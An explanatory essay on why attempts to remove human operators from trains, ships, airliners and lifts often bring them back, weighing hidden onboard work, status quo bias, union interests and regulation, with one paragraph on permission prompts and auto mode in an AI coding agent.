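# Why plans to remove human operators often bring them back: trains, ships, airliners and AI agents

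## What removing the human means, and the forms in which the human returns

London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 as a driverless system. Its designers also made it capable of running with no staff on board, according to *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road. The trains still carry attendants, who close the doors, according to Community of Metros' *Research* on automated lines.

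Similar cases occur on ships, in airliners and, more recently, in software that acts on its user's behalf. A redesign is meant to remove a person from a safety-critical loop, the cycle of watching, deciding and acting in which a mistake can kill people or do serious damage. Afterward, a person ends up doing much the same job as before. People disagree about why this happens, and it is uncertain how often it does, because cases in which the person was successfully removed are easy to overlook.

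### Kept, renamed or moved

A role that designers meant to abolish can survive in three ways: the employer keeps it, renames it or moves it somewhere else.

In February 1925 a team at Otis, the lift manufacturer, applied for a patent on a passenger lift that stopped by itself at every floor where someone had called it, but still had an operator. The operator pressed the floor buttons for passengers, worked the doors and started the car. The operator's panel also had an emergency switch, a slow-speed switch, a switch for skipping floors and a handwheel for reversing direction. The historian Lee Gray, in Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, takes the number of controls as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator, particularly in large buildings with fast lifts. The patent is evidence of what the designers intended, but it doesn't show what building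 owners went on to do.

Renaming is harder to spot, because a new title can go with a job that has changed a lot or hardly at all. The Office of Rail and Road deals with this by using "driver" for anyone on a train who controls its movement, including the staff London Underground calls operators. Other metros have "train captains", who stand among the passengers and have no cab. Whether such a person is still a driver under another name depends on their duties. Hunter and McDermid (2022), in *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines*, describe the attendant on a driverless train as someone who works the doors, helps passengers and drives during disruption, which means the attendant keeps part of the driver's job. On some metros that could run unstaffed, the attendant is there only for customer service, so the driver has gone even though an employee is on the train.

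A role moves when the person leaves the vehicle and does the work from somewhere else. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which applies to cargo ships. Under the code, a human master must be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. The master may work from a remote operations centre, where people monitor or control the ship from a distance, so the ship can sail with nobody on the bridge.

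An empty seat is therefore weak evidence that the human is gone. Stronger evidence would be that nobody, on board or elsewhere, has to watch that particular vehicle or stand ready to take it over in ordinary service, and that this stays true after the first serious failure. The staff roster offers a practical check, since a train still needs a human if the operating company has to cancel it when its attendant is ill.

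The modern passenger lift passes, because riders press a button and nobody follows the car's progress. Lifts do have emergency lines, and some have remote monitoring, but the person who answers a call from a stuck lift does a quite different job from the operator who once stood in it.

Control rooms are a harder case. On a fully unattended metro, equipment drives the train and watches the track. But when it detects an obstacle and stops the train, the Office of Rail and Road expects a competent person to authorise the restart and record the suspected cause and how it was resolved, so part of the driver's emergency work has moved to the control room. The number of vehicles per person helps to show whether most of the operator's job has gone or has only moved. One controller overseeing a whole line is not doing the work of thirty drivers, but one remote operator assigned to one ship may be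 doing most of what an officer on the bridge did. The IMO code treats this ratio as a safety matter, so if regulators have approved a centre's operators to control a single ship, adding a second ship may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval.

### Operators, monitors and backups

An operator carries out control actions such as steering, braking and opening doors. An onboard monitor is anyone kept on the vehicle to watch an automated system and step in when needed, whatever their job title. A backup operator, on board or remote, takes over when the automation fails or meets a case it cannot handle. One person often holds the last two roles, but a monitor has to pay attention the whole time, while a backup operator may be resting or busy with something else until called.

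Writers on AI policy use a parallel set of terms. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* sets out three models from the European Union's ethics guidelines. A human in the loop takes an active part in the process. A human on the loop only monitors the system as it runs. A human in command supervises at a higher level and can decide when to use the system. In practice, the difference between the first two is often whether the action waits or goes ahead when the person does nothing.

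Railways have the most exact vocabulary, the Grades of Automation (GoA), which come from an international standard for automated urban trains. The standard assigns each function involved in running a train to staff or to the technical system.

| Grade | Name | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | On-sight | Nearly everything, including keeping a safe distance and speed by eye |
| GoA1 | Non-automated | Drive, watch the track and work the doors; the system secures the route and the gap between trains, and partly supervises speed |
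| GoA2 | Semi-automated | Watch the track, work the doors, check that it is safe to start and handle emergencies; the system accelerates and brakes |
| GoA3 | Driverless | Put the train into and out of service, supervise its condition and handle emergencies; either staff or the system may work the doors |
| GoA4 | Unattended | Nothing on board; control-centre staff may share in handling emergencies |

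At GoA2 the machine drives the train, but the driver stays in the cab, and Hunter and McDermid remark that the driver's average day changes little from GoA1. A train can run without staff on board only at GoA4. Even then, the grade describes what the equipment can do, and the railway may choose to use less of it. The Docklands line, for example, nominally matches GoA3 although it could technically run at GoA4.

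In aviation, the proposals concern the second pilot. European rules require at least two flight crew on large commercial aeroplanes, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has studied two ways to relax this requirement. Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot is at the controls during the cruise while the other rests on board, serving as a backup operator for some hours. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), only one pilot is on board for the whole flight. EASA's examples of how an airline might compensate for the missing pilot include assistance from the ground, so the second pilot's work could move there.

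A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can to some degree operate without human interaction, and the phrase "to some degree" covers a wide range. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* gives the four degrees that the organisation used when it reviewed its treaties in 2021:

- Degree one: seafarers are on board and in control, with some automated processes and decision support.
- Degree two: people control the ship from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over.
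- Degree three: people control the ship from another location, with no seafarers on board.
- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes the decisions and determines actions by itself.

Only degree four comes close to removal, and the new code limits even that. Working from a late draft, Friedman (2026) argued in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the draft's demand for human oversight seems to contradict its definition of autonomy, and doubted whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The adopted text only partly resolves the contradiction. It uses "autonomous" for equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, even if a person supervises it. Crew or remote operators must still always be ready to take over, so an "autonomous ship" under the code is not left unattended.

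An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files or running commands. A permission prompt asks the user to approve a single action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally showed these prompts by default before running a command or changing a file. Such prompts put a human in the loop in the strict sense, since the agent waits for an answer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company made automated review the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026. Claude Code also has a setting that turns off every prompt, and a user who chooses it and then walks away has removed the human approver. Anthropic considers that unsafe in most situations.

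### Status quo bias and the rival explanations

Status quo bias is the tendency to favor an option because it is the current one, more than its merits and the expense and trouble of changing justify. Psychologists have found it in experiments, and it may seem to explain why a railway that has spent heavily on automation still pays attendants.

Keeping the present arrangement is not in itself evidence of bias, since a manager with no attachment to the attendant could make the same choice. Decades of accident records show how safe the staffed line has been, but the manager can only forecast how safe it would be without staff. Change also costs money, and a mistake may be hard to reverse.

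Showing bias takes more evidence, and the reversal test is one way to look for it. People who think a change in one direction is bad must say whether the opposite change would be good. If they reject that too, they must explain why the present level is best. Someone who opposes cutting the crew from two to one should be able to explain why three would not be better still. They may have a good answer, such as that a third person adds cost and little safety, and the test only requires them to give it.

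It can be hard to tell whether people reject automation out of attachment to the familiar or out of reasonable caution, and the behaviour of early lift passengers fits both equally well. In an account broadcast by New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), people walked into the driverless lifts of 1900, saw no operator and walked straight out again. The same broadcast describes passengers on older lifts who jumped for a moving car, fell half inside and were badly hurt. The new lifts had safety bumpers and stopped automatically, but a rider in 1900 had little way of knowing how well these worked.

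Three explanations compete to account for returns to the status quo:

- People on board do work that nothing yet replaces. Some of it appears on no list of tasks, so designers find out about it only when they try to run the system without the person.
- Bias and interests protect the old arrangement. Passengers, managers, unions and officials may favour the existing crew because it is familiar or because they gain from it, and so it outlasts its usefulness.
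- The safety rule pulls designs back. Regulators ask for an equivalent level of safety, meaning proof that a new arrangement is at least as safe as the one it replaces, and the easiest way to match what a crew does may be to keep the crew.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same train, but they lead to different expectations. If crews do real work, removing them should cause more accidents or longer disruption unless equipment or staff elsewhere take over that work. If bias or interests are responsible, crews should remain even where good evidence shows that service is just as safe without them, and should last longest where their defenders are strongest. If the rule is responsible, developers would fail to win approval because they lack data about a system that nobody has yet run, however safe it actually is.

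### Why returns are easier to notice than removals

All three explanations assume that returns are common, but returns may seem common partly because of how people collect examples. Passengers see the attendant on a driverless train every day, but people who use lifts don't notice the missing operator. A list of cases drawn from memory will therefore include too many returns, and an explanation that fits the list may explain little more than what people remember.

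The best-known count of completed removals seems at first to confirm that they are rare. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) examined what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 United States census. Many had disappeared, some because demand fell (boardinghouse keepers) and some because a technology became obsolete (telegraph operators). Bessen could attribute the disappearance largely to automation in only one case, lift operators.

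Bessen's count shows how seldom automation abolishes a whole occupation, but it is weak evidence of how often a redesign succeeds in removing a particular person from a safety-critical role. An occupation disappears from a census only when almost nobody in the country does it. If a metro took the driver off every train, "train driver" would remain in the statistics because other railways still employed drivers. The count also stops in 2010, before the current generation of AI.

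Whether an attempt to remove the operator seems to have failed also depends on when someone looks. Lifts without operators ran in private houses and small apartment buildings around 1900. In May 1925, three months after filing the design that kept an operator, the same Otis team filed another that needed none. Yet in 1945, as New Hampshire Public Radio recounts, a strike by lift operators brought New York City to a halt. An observer that year could reasonably have concluded that the attempt to remove them had failed. Operators are now so uncommon that the transit authority's plan to reassign two dozen of them, at five of New York's deepest stations, drew protests, according to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*.

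Telephone exchanges were also slow to automate. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond notes that in 1910 only about 300,000 of more than 11 million American subscribers could dial their own calls. The Bell companies did not install an automated system in a large city until 1922, two decades after engineers had demonstrated the technology. Some of today's cases in which human operators have returned may also be slow removals that are not yet complete.

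A fairer sample would start from announced plans, before anyone knows how they turned out, and follow each for a fixed number of years. It would include Glasgow's Subway. STV News' *Subway to shut for four Sundays over summer for driverless train trials* (2026) reports that the Subway's operator plans to run trains in 2027 without drivers or any need for staff on board, which would be a first for the United Kingdom. In The Blantyre Telegraph's *Driverless Subway Trains coming to Glasgow* (2025), the operator's director of transport operations said that "some staff presence within the system" might still be necessary after that. Whether Glasgow counts as a removal or a return will depend on where those staff work, and the director did not specify whether that would be on the trains, in the stations or in the control room.

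## The case that onboard staff do work no task list shows

A plan to run trains without staff usually starts from a list of the driver's tasks, such as braking, watching the track and closing the doors. People who defend onboard staff say these lists are incomplete. Drivers and pilots also spot small faults early, judge whether something odd on a platform or an instrument matters, and improvise when the manual doesn't cover a situation. When they do this well, nothing goes wrong, so nobody writes a report. On this view, a railway that brings the attendant back is correcting the mistake of relying on an incomplete list.

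For *The eyes and ears of the railway*, Fisher and Chung (2025) interviewed British train drivers about how they judge hazards in ordinary running and what they do when an instruction conflicts with their own expertise. Fisher and Chung attribute part of the railway's safety to "embodied knowledge", which drivers acquire by doing the job, and say that organisations often overlook frontline workers when writing safety programmes and training.

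### Why automation leaves the operator with the hardest work

The classic version of the argument is about factories and power plants. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe an irony in her sense as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

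Her argument begins with a designer who sees the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove them from the system. But the designer can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, often with little equipment to help.

After automation, operators mainly check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can steady a process with a few small adjustments, but one who is out of practice may overcorrect and make it oscillate. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Automation also tends to fail in unusual conditions, so operators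 need more skill than before when they have had the least practice.

This problem can stay hidden for years because the people who ran the first automated plants had learned by controlling them by hand. Bainbridge warned that their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

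Bainbridge explains why a job can become harder as designers remove parts of it. Her argument is no particular reason to keep someone on board a vehicle, since the operators she described already worked in control rooms. It is also partly an argument against keeping an attendant or second pilot, because a person kept mainly for emergencies loses practice too, and people are poor at watching for rare events.

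### The substitution myth and the grades of automation

Human-factors researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The railway's Grades of Automation make this belief easy to accept, because each grade moves another function from staff to equipment, and a train with no staff on board looks like the natural last step.

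Niels Brandenburger of the German Aerospace Center disputes this linear picture in the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*. At GoA2, the driver no longer regulates the train's speed but must still monitor the instruments and the track. In Brandenburger's research, staff had a more balanced workload and less fatigue at GoA3 and GoA4 than at GoA2. If that holds generally, a railway that automates one step at a time may make the staff's job worse before making it better. The evidence is thin, since Brandenburger's summary chart mixes observed effects with hypothesised ones and has no comparable measure of performance at GoA3.

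Brandenburger expects engineers to manage the first 70 to 80 percent of main-line automation, which includes driving better than a human in routine conditions. The rest includes failures of the system that enforces speed limits, faults that are hard to diagnose, bad weather and sports fans forcing the doors open. The percentages are a personal estimate that nobody has measured. Brandenburger argues that each further step costs more and achieves less, so at some point it is cheaper to keep someone who can solve problems and talk to people.

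That person doesn't have to be on the train. Brandenburger favours equipment that detects when it has reached its limits and alerts remote staff, who then step in. According to *Automation Myth #1*, the Nuremberg metro retrained its drivers as service staff who work in the stations and deal with problems on the spot. Both arrangements still rely on human judgment, which is hard to replace, without keeping anyone in the cab.

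To avoid the substitution myth, researchers have to study everyone whose work might change. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) covers onboard personnel and traffic controllers as well as drivers, even though GoA2 formally changes only the driver's job. It combines task analysis with a simulation involving several kinds of staff.

### What Helsinki's metro drivers did

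Helsinki planned to automate its metro fully by the end of 2014, with nobody in the cab and a control room supervising the trains. While the metro still had drivers, *Hidden roles of the train driver* (Karvonen, Aaltonen, Wahlström and colleagues, 2011) investigated what they contributed.

The researchers interviewed 12 people: three drivers, four traffic controllers and five who did both jobs. They rode in the cab with four drivers during normal shifts, staying silent for a full run before asking questions. Afterwards they showed participants photos and video of their own work and asked them to explain it. They also analysed the metro's log of unusual events from 2006 to 2010. The full study, which Karvonen (2019) reprinted in *User Experience Goals in Human-Centred Design of Safety-Critical Systems*, divides the driver's job into operating the train, looking after passengers, watching events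 outside and dealing with exceptional situations.

Some of what they found would be easy to miss from an office:

- The newer trains set off many alarms in normal running. Drivers knew that these were false because they came at the same places on the track. Without drivers, the alarms would go to controllers who might not be able to tell.
- Once the train doors had closed to within 10 centimetres of each other, they would not reopen by themselves. Drivers checked the mirror for a trapped wrist or bag.
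- Drivers running late made up time by shortening stops at stations where few people were waiting.
- At shift changes, which were over quickly, drivers told each other about current faults and traffic.
- The tunnels had no walkway beside the track for evacuation, and drivers knew the nearest way out from each section.

A worker who was both a driver and a controller told the researchers, "The driver is our eyes on the field." One participant described a driver who made an emergency stop after a truck fell from a bridge onto the line. The planned system would have had no equipment for detecting intruders or obstacles on the track, because the city expected Helsinki's weather to stop it from working.

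The log gives some idea of how often the metro needed a person on the spot. Over the five years, passengers pulled emergency handles 621 times, or more than twice a week. About 90 percent of these pulls were mischief or the work of children who didn't know better, but each time the driver had to check the track and reset the handle, which took three to ten minutes. Staff also recorded 269 technical door problems and 205 cases of trespassing on the track. The control room dealt with other faults, such as those in the points, without needing the driver.

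Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their study. The transport company chose the participants, who were discussing a plan to abolish the driver's job. The log records how often events happened, but not how much worse they would have been on an unstaffed train. The researchers did not compare Helsinki with a metro already running without drivers, and they said it was difficult to determine whether automation would make the line safer or less safe.

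Helsinki never found out, because in 2012 the city scaled the project back to trains with an operator on board, who would close the doors and manage other functions. In January 2015, the city council backed the decision to end the contracts with Siemens, as Railway Gazette International reported. The transport operator said the two sides could not agree on how to finish on time at an acceptable cost. A major difficulty was that the older and newer trains had doors in different places, which made it hard to install matching platform doors. Siemens disputed the grounds for the termination, but in 2020 a Helsinki court held Siemens responsible for the delays, according to DLA Piper (2020), the law firm that represented the transport operator.

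The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that drivers do hidden work. None of the published reasons was that the city had found it needed its drivers' judgment, and a newer fleet with uniform doors might have removed the main technical obstacle.

The plans that followed keep a driver. Kaupunkiliikenne's *Metro capacity and reliability improvement* (2022), from the city's transport company, sets out a GoA2 system and leaves a decision on GoA4 for later. The planners considered running empty trains automatically to and from the depot, but decided that the benefits did not justify the measures needed to control the risks. Railway Gazette International (2026) reported that in January 2026 the manufacturer CAF won a contract worth more than €60 million to supply the new control system. Trains will run unattended only when they reverse at the ends of the lines. The city had meant the cabs on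 CAF's existing trains to be temporary, but they will stay in use.

Even the original project might have kept staff on the trains. RMT London Calling, a British rail union's website, reported that 130 guards would replace Helsinki's 83 drivers, because guards often had to work in pairs for their own safety. The guards would earn €2,200 a month, compared with €2,800 to €3,000 for drivers. The union feared that the guards were there only to reassure the public and would go once passengers were used to driverless trains. If the union was right, the guards were there more because of public attitudes than to do work that only they could do. *Increasing metro capacity and reliability* (2020), from the city operator HKL, gives a different reason for modest savings. A fully automated metro needs fewer but more highly skilled people, so the wage bill falls by less than the headcount.

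### The pilots' case and the 50 million events

Pilot unions, which campaign under the slogan "Safety Starts With 2", make a similar argument about the cockpit. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American union, sets it out at length in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024). On a normal flight, one pilot flies while the other monitors the flight path and the aircraft's systems, handles the radio and makes sure the crew completes its checklists. Each can catch the other's mistakes or take over if the other falls ill. In an emergency, one can keep flying while the other works on the problem.

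ALPA adds that pilots often step in because the automation is doing something badly or air traffic control wants a change. Pilots consider this routine and don't report it, and no safety reporting system records how often it happens. A manufacturer that relied on incident reports to design a replacement for pilots would therefore have no record of most of this work.

*Aviation's Safeguard* (Freeze, 2022), an article in ALPA's magazine, describes two pilots handling an emergency for which they had no written procedure. In April 1984, an Eastern Airlines DC-9 had just left Atlanta when the thrust reverser on its right engine swung open. The reverser directs thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing, and its opening in flight rolled the plane to the right. The pilots shut down the engine, made a slow climbing turn barely fast enough for the wings to hold the plane up, and landed safely.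 The case shows the value of improvisation, but Freeze doesn't separate what each pilot did, so it is hard to tell whether one alone would have failed.

ALPA cites statistics to show that such interventions are common. It says that pilots intervene to manage a malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights, and that 99.9994 percent of the malfunctions they handle do not end in an accident. It also credits crews of at least two with preventing an accident in an estimated 50 million events.

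The 20 percent comes from safety audits in which observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights and note what the crew has to deal with. The 50 million appears to be 20 percent of 250 million flights. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA published a similar calculation in 2019, based on about 244 million airline flights between 2007 and 2016. ALPA's success rate fits the same calculation, because it implies about 300 accidents in 50 million events.

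The figure of 50 million is good evidence that malfunctions are common and that crews nearly always cope with them. ALPA says malfunctions rarely lead to more than a maintenance report because pilots intervene decisively. But the total doesn't separate malfunctions that would have caused an accident without the crew's intervention from those that would have been harmless anyway, so it is poor evidence of how many accidents crews prevented.

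The figure is even less informative about the second pilot, because airliners carry at least two and the data contain no flights with one pilot to compare against. The total would be the same even if a lone pilot could have handled almost all of the 50 million events. But if one event in 10,000 needed a second pilot to prevent an accident, flying with one pilot would have meant 5,000 more accidents in about a decade, on top of the 300 or so that happened. A count of successes by two-person crews can't show whether the true share is one in 10,000 or zero. Simulator trials that put one pilot alone in the cockpit test this more directly.

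Freeze recalls that when the Boeing 737 entered production in the late 1960s, ALPA wanted a third crew member as an extra set of eyes, ears and hands. The union accepted two only after testing satisfied it that two were safe. This history weakens any claim that two is obviously the right number, but it also suggests that evidence can change the union's position.

### If the work can be listed, can a machine do it?

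Work missing from a task list can be added to it. Karvonen and colleagues broke the Helsinki drivers' job into a table of 19 subtasks, and an engineer could look for a way to replace each one. More sensitive doors could detect a trapped wrist, and software could store the places where false alarms occur. Designers can also change the surroundings so that nobody needs to do the work. A wall with doors along the platform edge keeps people off the track at stations, which leaves less for a driver to watch for. When Helsinki cancelled its project, Siemens pointed out that it had opened automated metro lines in Barcelona, Budapest and Paris over the same period. Those cities had evidently replaced enough of the driver's work, or made enough of it unnecessary, to run trains without drivers.

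Defenders of onboard staff can reply that some entries in such a table are not really tasks. One of the 19 is "interpreting events in the environment", which covers the truck that fell from the bridge and any other unexpected event. An engineer can learn from this entry that the driver does it, but not how to build something that can. New equipment also creates new work. Karvonen and colleagues expected snow, ice and sand to jam Helsinki's planned platform doors, and somebody would have to clear them.

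Machine learning weakens this reply. Bainbridge's designer could automate only what they could describe, but engineers can now train a system on examples instead of specifying every rule. The difficulty then becomes showing that the system will behave well in situations unlike those examples. ALPA lists verifying adaptable systems among the technical barriers to smaller crews.

The amount of work left for a person probably depends on how much the operating company controls the surroundings. A metro in a sealed tunnel encounters a limited range of events, and its builders can reduce that range further. A main-line train or an airliner encounters weather and other traffic that no designer controls, so the list of staff tasks is likely to stay incomplete for longer.

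The Helsinki interviews and the audits of airline flights suggest that people on board do real work that plans tend to miss. They are much weaker evidence that this work is why the people stay, or that it has to be done on board. A transport operator could test both points by recording interventions before it removes anyone, including what the person noticed, what they did, whether the equipment or someone elsewhere could have handled it, and, in a crew of two, who acted. It could then track the same kinds of event after the change. If accidents or long delays became more common, the lost work mattered; otherwise, the new system had replaced it or the service had never needed it.

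## The case that bias and interests protect the old arrangement

Suppose a railway records every intervention its attendants make and finds almost nothing that equipment or a controller could not have handled. The attendants may keep their obsolete jobs anyway, without anybody being foolish or dishonest. Passengers like having them there, the official who approves an unstaffed train will have to answer for any death on it, and the attendants' union can stop the service. Those who would lose their jobs know it and have good reason to fight the change, while a passenger who might save a few pence a trip has little reason to fight for it.

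This explanation combines two claims that need different evidence: that bias leads people to misjudge the merits of a change, and that people who may judge those merits correctly still resist the change because they would lose by it.

### Preferring an option because it is already in place

For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave a multiple-choice questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, students chose whether to invest an inheritance in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read only that they had inherited a large sum. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four investments, and that moving it would cost almost nothing in tax and fees. No student saw two versions of the same question.

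Students chose an option more often when it was labelled as the present arrangement. If N percent chose it when no option had that label, about 17 + 0.83N percent chose it when it had the label, and 0.83N percent chose it when a rival did. An option that would get half the vote on neutral terms therefore gets 58.5 percent as the status quo and 41.5 percent as the challenger. A bias of this size could decide a close argument about crews, but it could not preserve an arrangement that nearly everyone thought worse, because an option with 10 percent support on neutral terms would get only about 25 percent as the status quo.

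*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the questions with Americans recruited online. The effect appeared in three of them and was strongest when participants divided a highway safety budget. It was weak or absent when they chose the colour of a car. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour costs nothing and has a certain result, whereas the other questions left room to imagine costs that the text didn't mention. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had raised a similar doubt about the budget question, since a student might sensibly assume that somebody had chosen the existing split for a reason. The budget question is the closest of the four to a regulator's decision about crews, but its result is also one of the hardest to attribute to bias alone.

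Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied choices with real money at stake. Harvard employees could change their health plan every year, but usually only 3 or 4 percent did. To find out whether this was bias or settled preference, the researchers compared long-standing members with new employees of the same age, who had no existing plan to keep. Among those aged 32 to 41, 33 percent of people who had enrolled before 1980 were in the old Blue Cross plan, compared with 12 percent of recent enrollees. Other age groups showed the same pattern. However, some of the long-standing members may have stayed to keep their doctor. Hundreds of them did switch when Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that also let them choose their own physician.

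The pension data show more inertia but less evidence of bias. Once a year, university staff could change for free how they split future contributions between bonds and shares, yet only 28 percent had ever done so. But new members split their money much as old ones did, so the old members' choices may still have suited them.

### Blame for acting, and distrust after an error

A regulator who approves an unstaffed train can cause a death, but refusing can also cause deaths if the train would have avoided accidents that human drivers have. Nobody will be able to name the victims of a refusal. Psychologists call it "omission bias" when people judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from failing to act.

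*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 49 results from 21 samples and found a moderate omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The bias was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in people's own decisions. An official who doesn't share the bias may still expect the public to show it after a crash. Refusing an application to remove the crew is then a sensible way to protect a career, so the public's bias gives the official an interest in keeping the crew.

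People also seem to forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. If passengers react the same way, one widely reported failure could bring drivers back to a train line that has a better overall record than it had with them.

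Later experiments found that people do not always distrust machines. In 2018 the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, although experienced forecasters gave it less. The 2018 finding suggests another reason to keep an attendant with a stop button, since a little human control may be enough to make the public accept the automation. None of these experiments put anyone's life at risk, so they are a weak guide to how passengers would behave.

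### Why two pilots and not three?

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test described earlier for arguments about raising human intelligence (*The Reversal Test*, 2006). If a quantity can take many values, there will be very few from which a small move either way makes things worse. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them, so people who reject changes in both directions owe an explanation.

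People who want two pilots in the cockpit, rather than one or three, can argue that each extra pilot adds less safety than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot collapses on one flight in a million, and that pilots collapse independently of each other. A second pilot reduces the chance that nobody can fly the aircraft from one in a million to one in a trillion, which leaves almost no risk for a third to remove. This is a reason not to add a third pilot, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could do the second pilot's job. If an automatic system could land the aircraft safely in 999 of every 1,000 such emergencies, a lone pilot with that system would bring the risk to one in a billion. Illness is also only one of the reasons for a second pilot. Another is sharing the work in an emergency, which is harder to quantify.

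Bostrom and Ord allow other answers, and three of them carry over to aircraft:

- **Adaptation.** Evolution may already have found the best value for a biological trait, such as the size of the heart relative to the body. Airlines and regulators have similarly adjusted crews over decades of accidents and cost-cutting, including [removing the flight engineer]. The answer fails if conditions have changed since, and new automation is exactly that kind of change.
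- **Transition costs.** Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles all suit people of the present height, so Bostrom and Ord accept that leaving height alone is reasonable. Airliners, training and procedures likewise assume two pilots. But the expense of converting them comes once and the savings continue, so the answer is strong for an airliner already in service and weaker for one that engineers design for a single pilot from the start.
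- **Risk.** Uncertainty is not enough, because an untried arrangement may also turn out better than expected. The expected losses must exceed the expected gains. Airliners crash so rarely that a smaller crew could make them much more dangerous but only slightly safer, which gives this answer real force unless the savings are very large.

The test is also weaker for crew sizes than for intelligence. Bostrom and Ord designed it for quantities that vary continuously, and they note that it gives a less definite result when the proposed change is large. Crews come in whole numbers, and going from two to one halves the crew. With only a handful of possible sizes, it would not be surprising if the present one were best. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom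 and Ord believed, and that they missed one way to satisfy it.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a second version for people who object that change is risky or disruptive. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to cause slight brain damage in everyone. A safe treatment would permanently raise intelligence by enough to offset the damage, and most people would want it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken the treatment without any poison. Someone who would take the treatment and then let the poison disappear therefore has a strong reason to accept the treatment on its own, and has already taken its risks and disruption into account.

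In a cockpit version, air traffic becomes so complicated that airliners would need a third pilot. Airlines instead install equipment that takes over enough of the work for two pilots to manage. If traffic later became simpler again, few people would want airlines to remove the equipment to give both pilots more to do.

The comparison fails here because people in the original story become cleverer if nobody does anything, whereas the second pilot stays in the cockpit unless an airline decides otherwise. The test is a good argument for the equipment, but removing the second pilot needs a separate argument.

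Neither test detects self-interest. A union that always wants a larger crew passes the first test, because it thinks a smaller crew would be worse and a larger one better. In 1943 and again in 1949, for example, the American firemen's and engineers' unions each sought an extra member of their own craft in the engine rooms of multiple-unit diesels. Emergency boards, which the president appoints to investigate railway disputes, turned the unions down each time. One of them, Emergency Board No. 70, examined the firemen's claim on grounds of safety and efficiency.

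### Firemen on locomotives without a fire

The fireman's main job on a steam locomotive was to keep up the steam. Diesels have no fire to tend, yet railways in Canada and the United States employed firemen on them for decades. In Canada the job came back after railways had shown they could manage without it.

Canadian National began running diesel switching engines around Montreal without firemen in 1934, and by 1943 it had six, all working to its satisfaction. Canadian Pacific also started running its diesel switchers without firemen. In 1943, both companies agreed to put firemen on these engines. According to the Royal Commission (1957) that later investigated, Canadian National did so under pressure from the firemen's and engineers' unions, and one of its officers testified that the aim was good industrial relations in wartime. A contract that Canadian Pacific signed in 1948 extended the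 rule to most locomotives, but exempted yard engines with no more than 90,000 pounds resting on their driving wheels. The commissioners could see no reason why that weight should affect safety.

Canadian Pacific tried to drop the firemen in 1956, and a strike followed in January 1957. The government set up the commission to settle the dispute. It heard 119 witnesses, and its members rode many miles in locomotive cabs.

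The union's argument resembled the one about hidden work. It said that firemen watched the left side of the engine and passed on hand signals that the engineer couldn't see from the right, and that local conditions at some places made it impossible to signal to the engineer directly. The commissioners visited every place the union wanted them to see. The union's lawyer then conceded that the union had been mistaken, except about a few spots in Toronto, where the company was introducing engines with controls on both sides.

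The fireman's remaining duty was to keep a lookout. On freight trains another crew member, the head-end trainman, already rode on the left of the cab and could do this. Yard engines carried only the engineer and the fireman, so the union had a stronger case for keeping firemen there.

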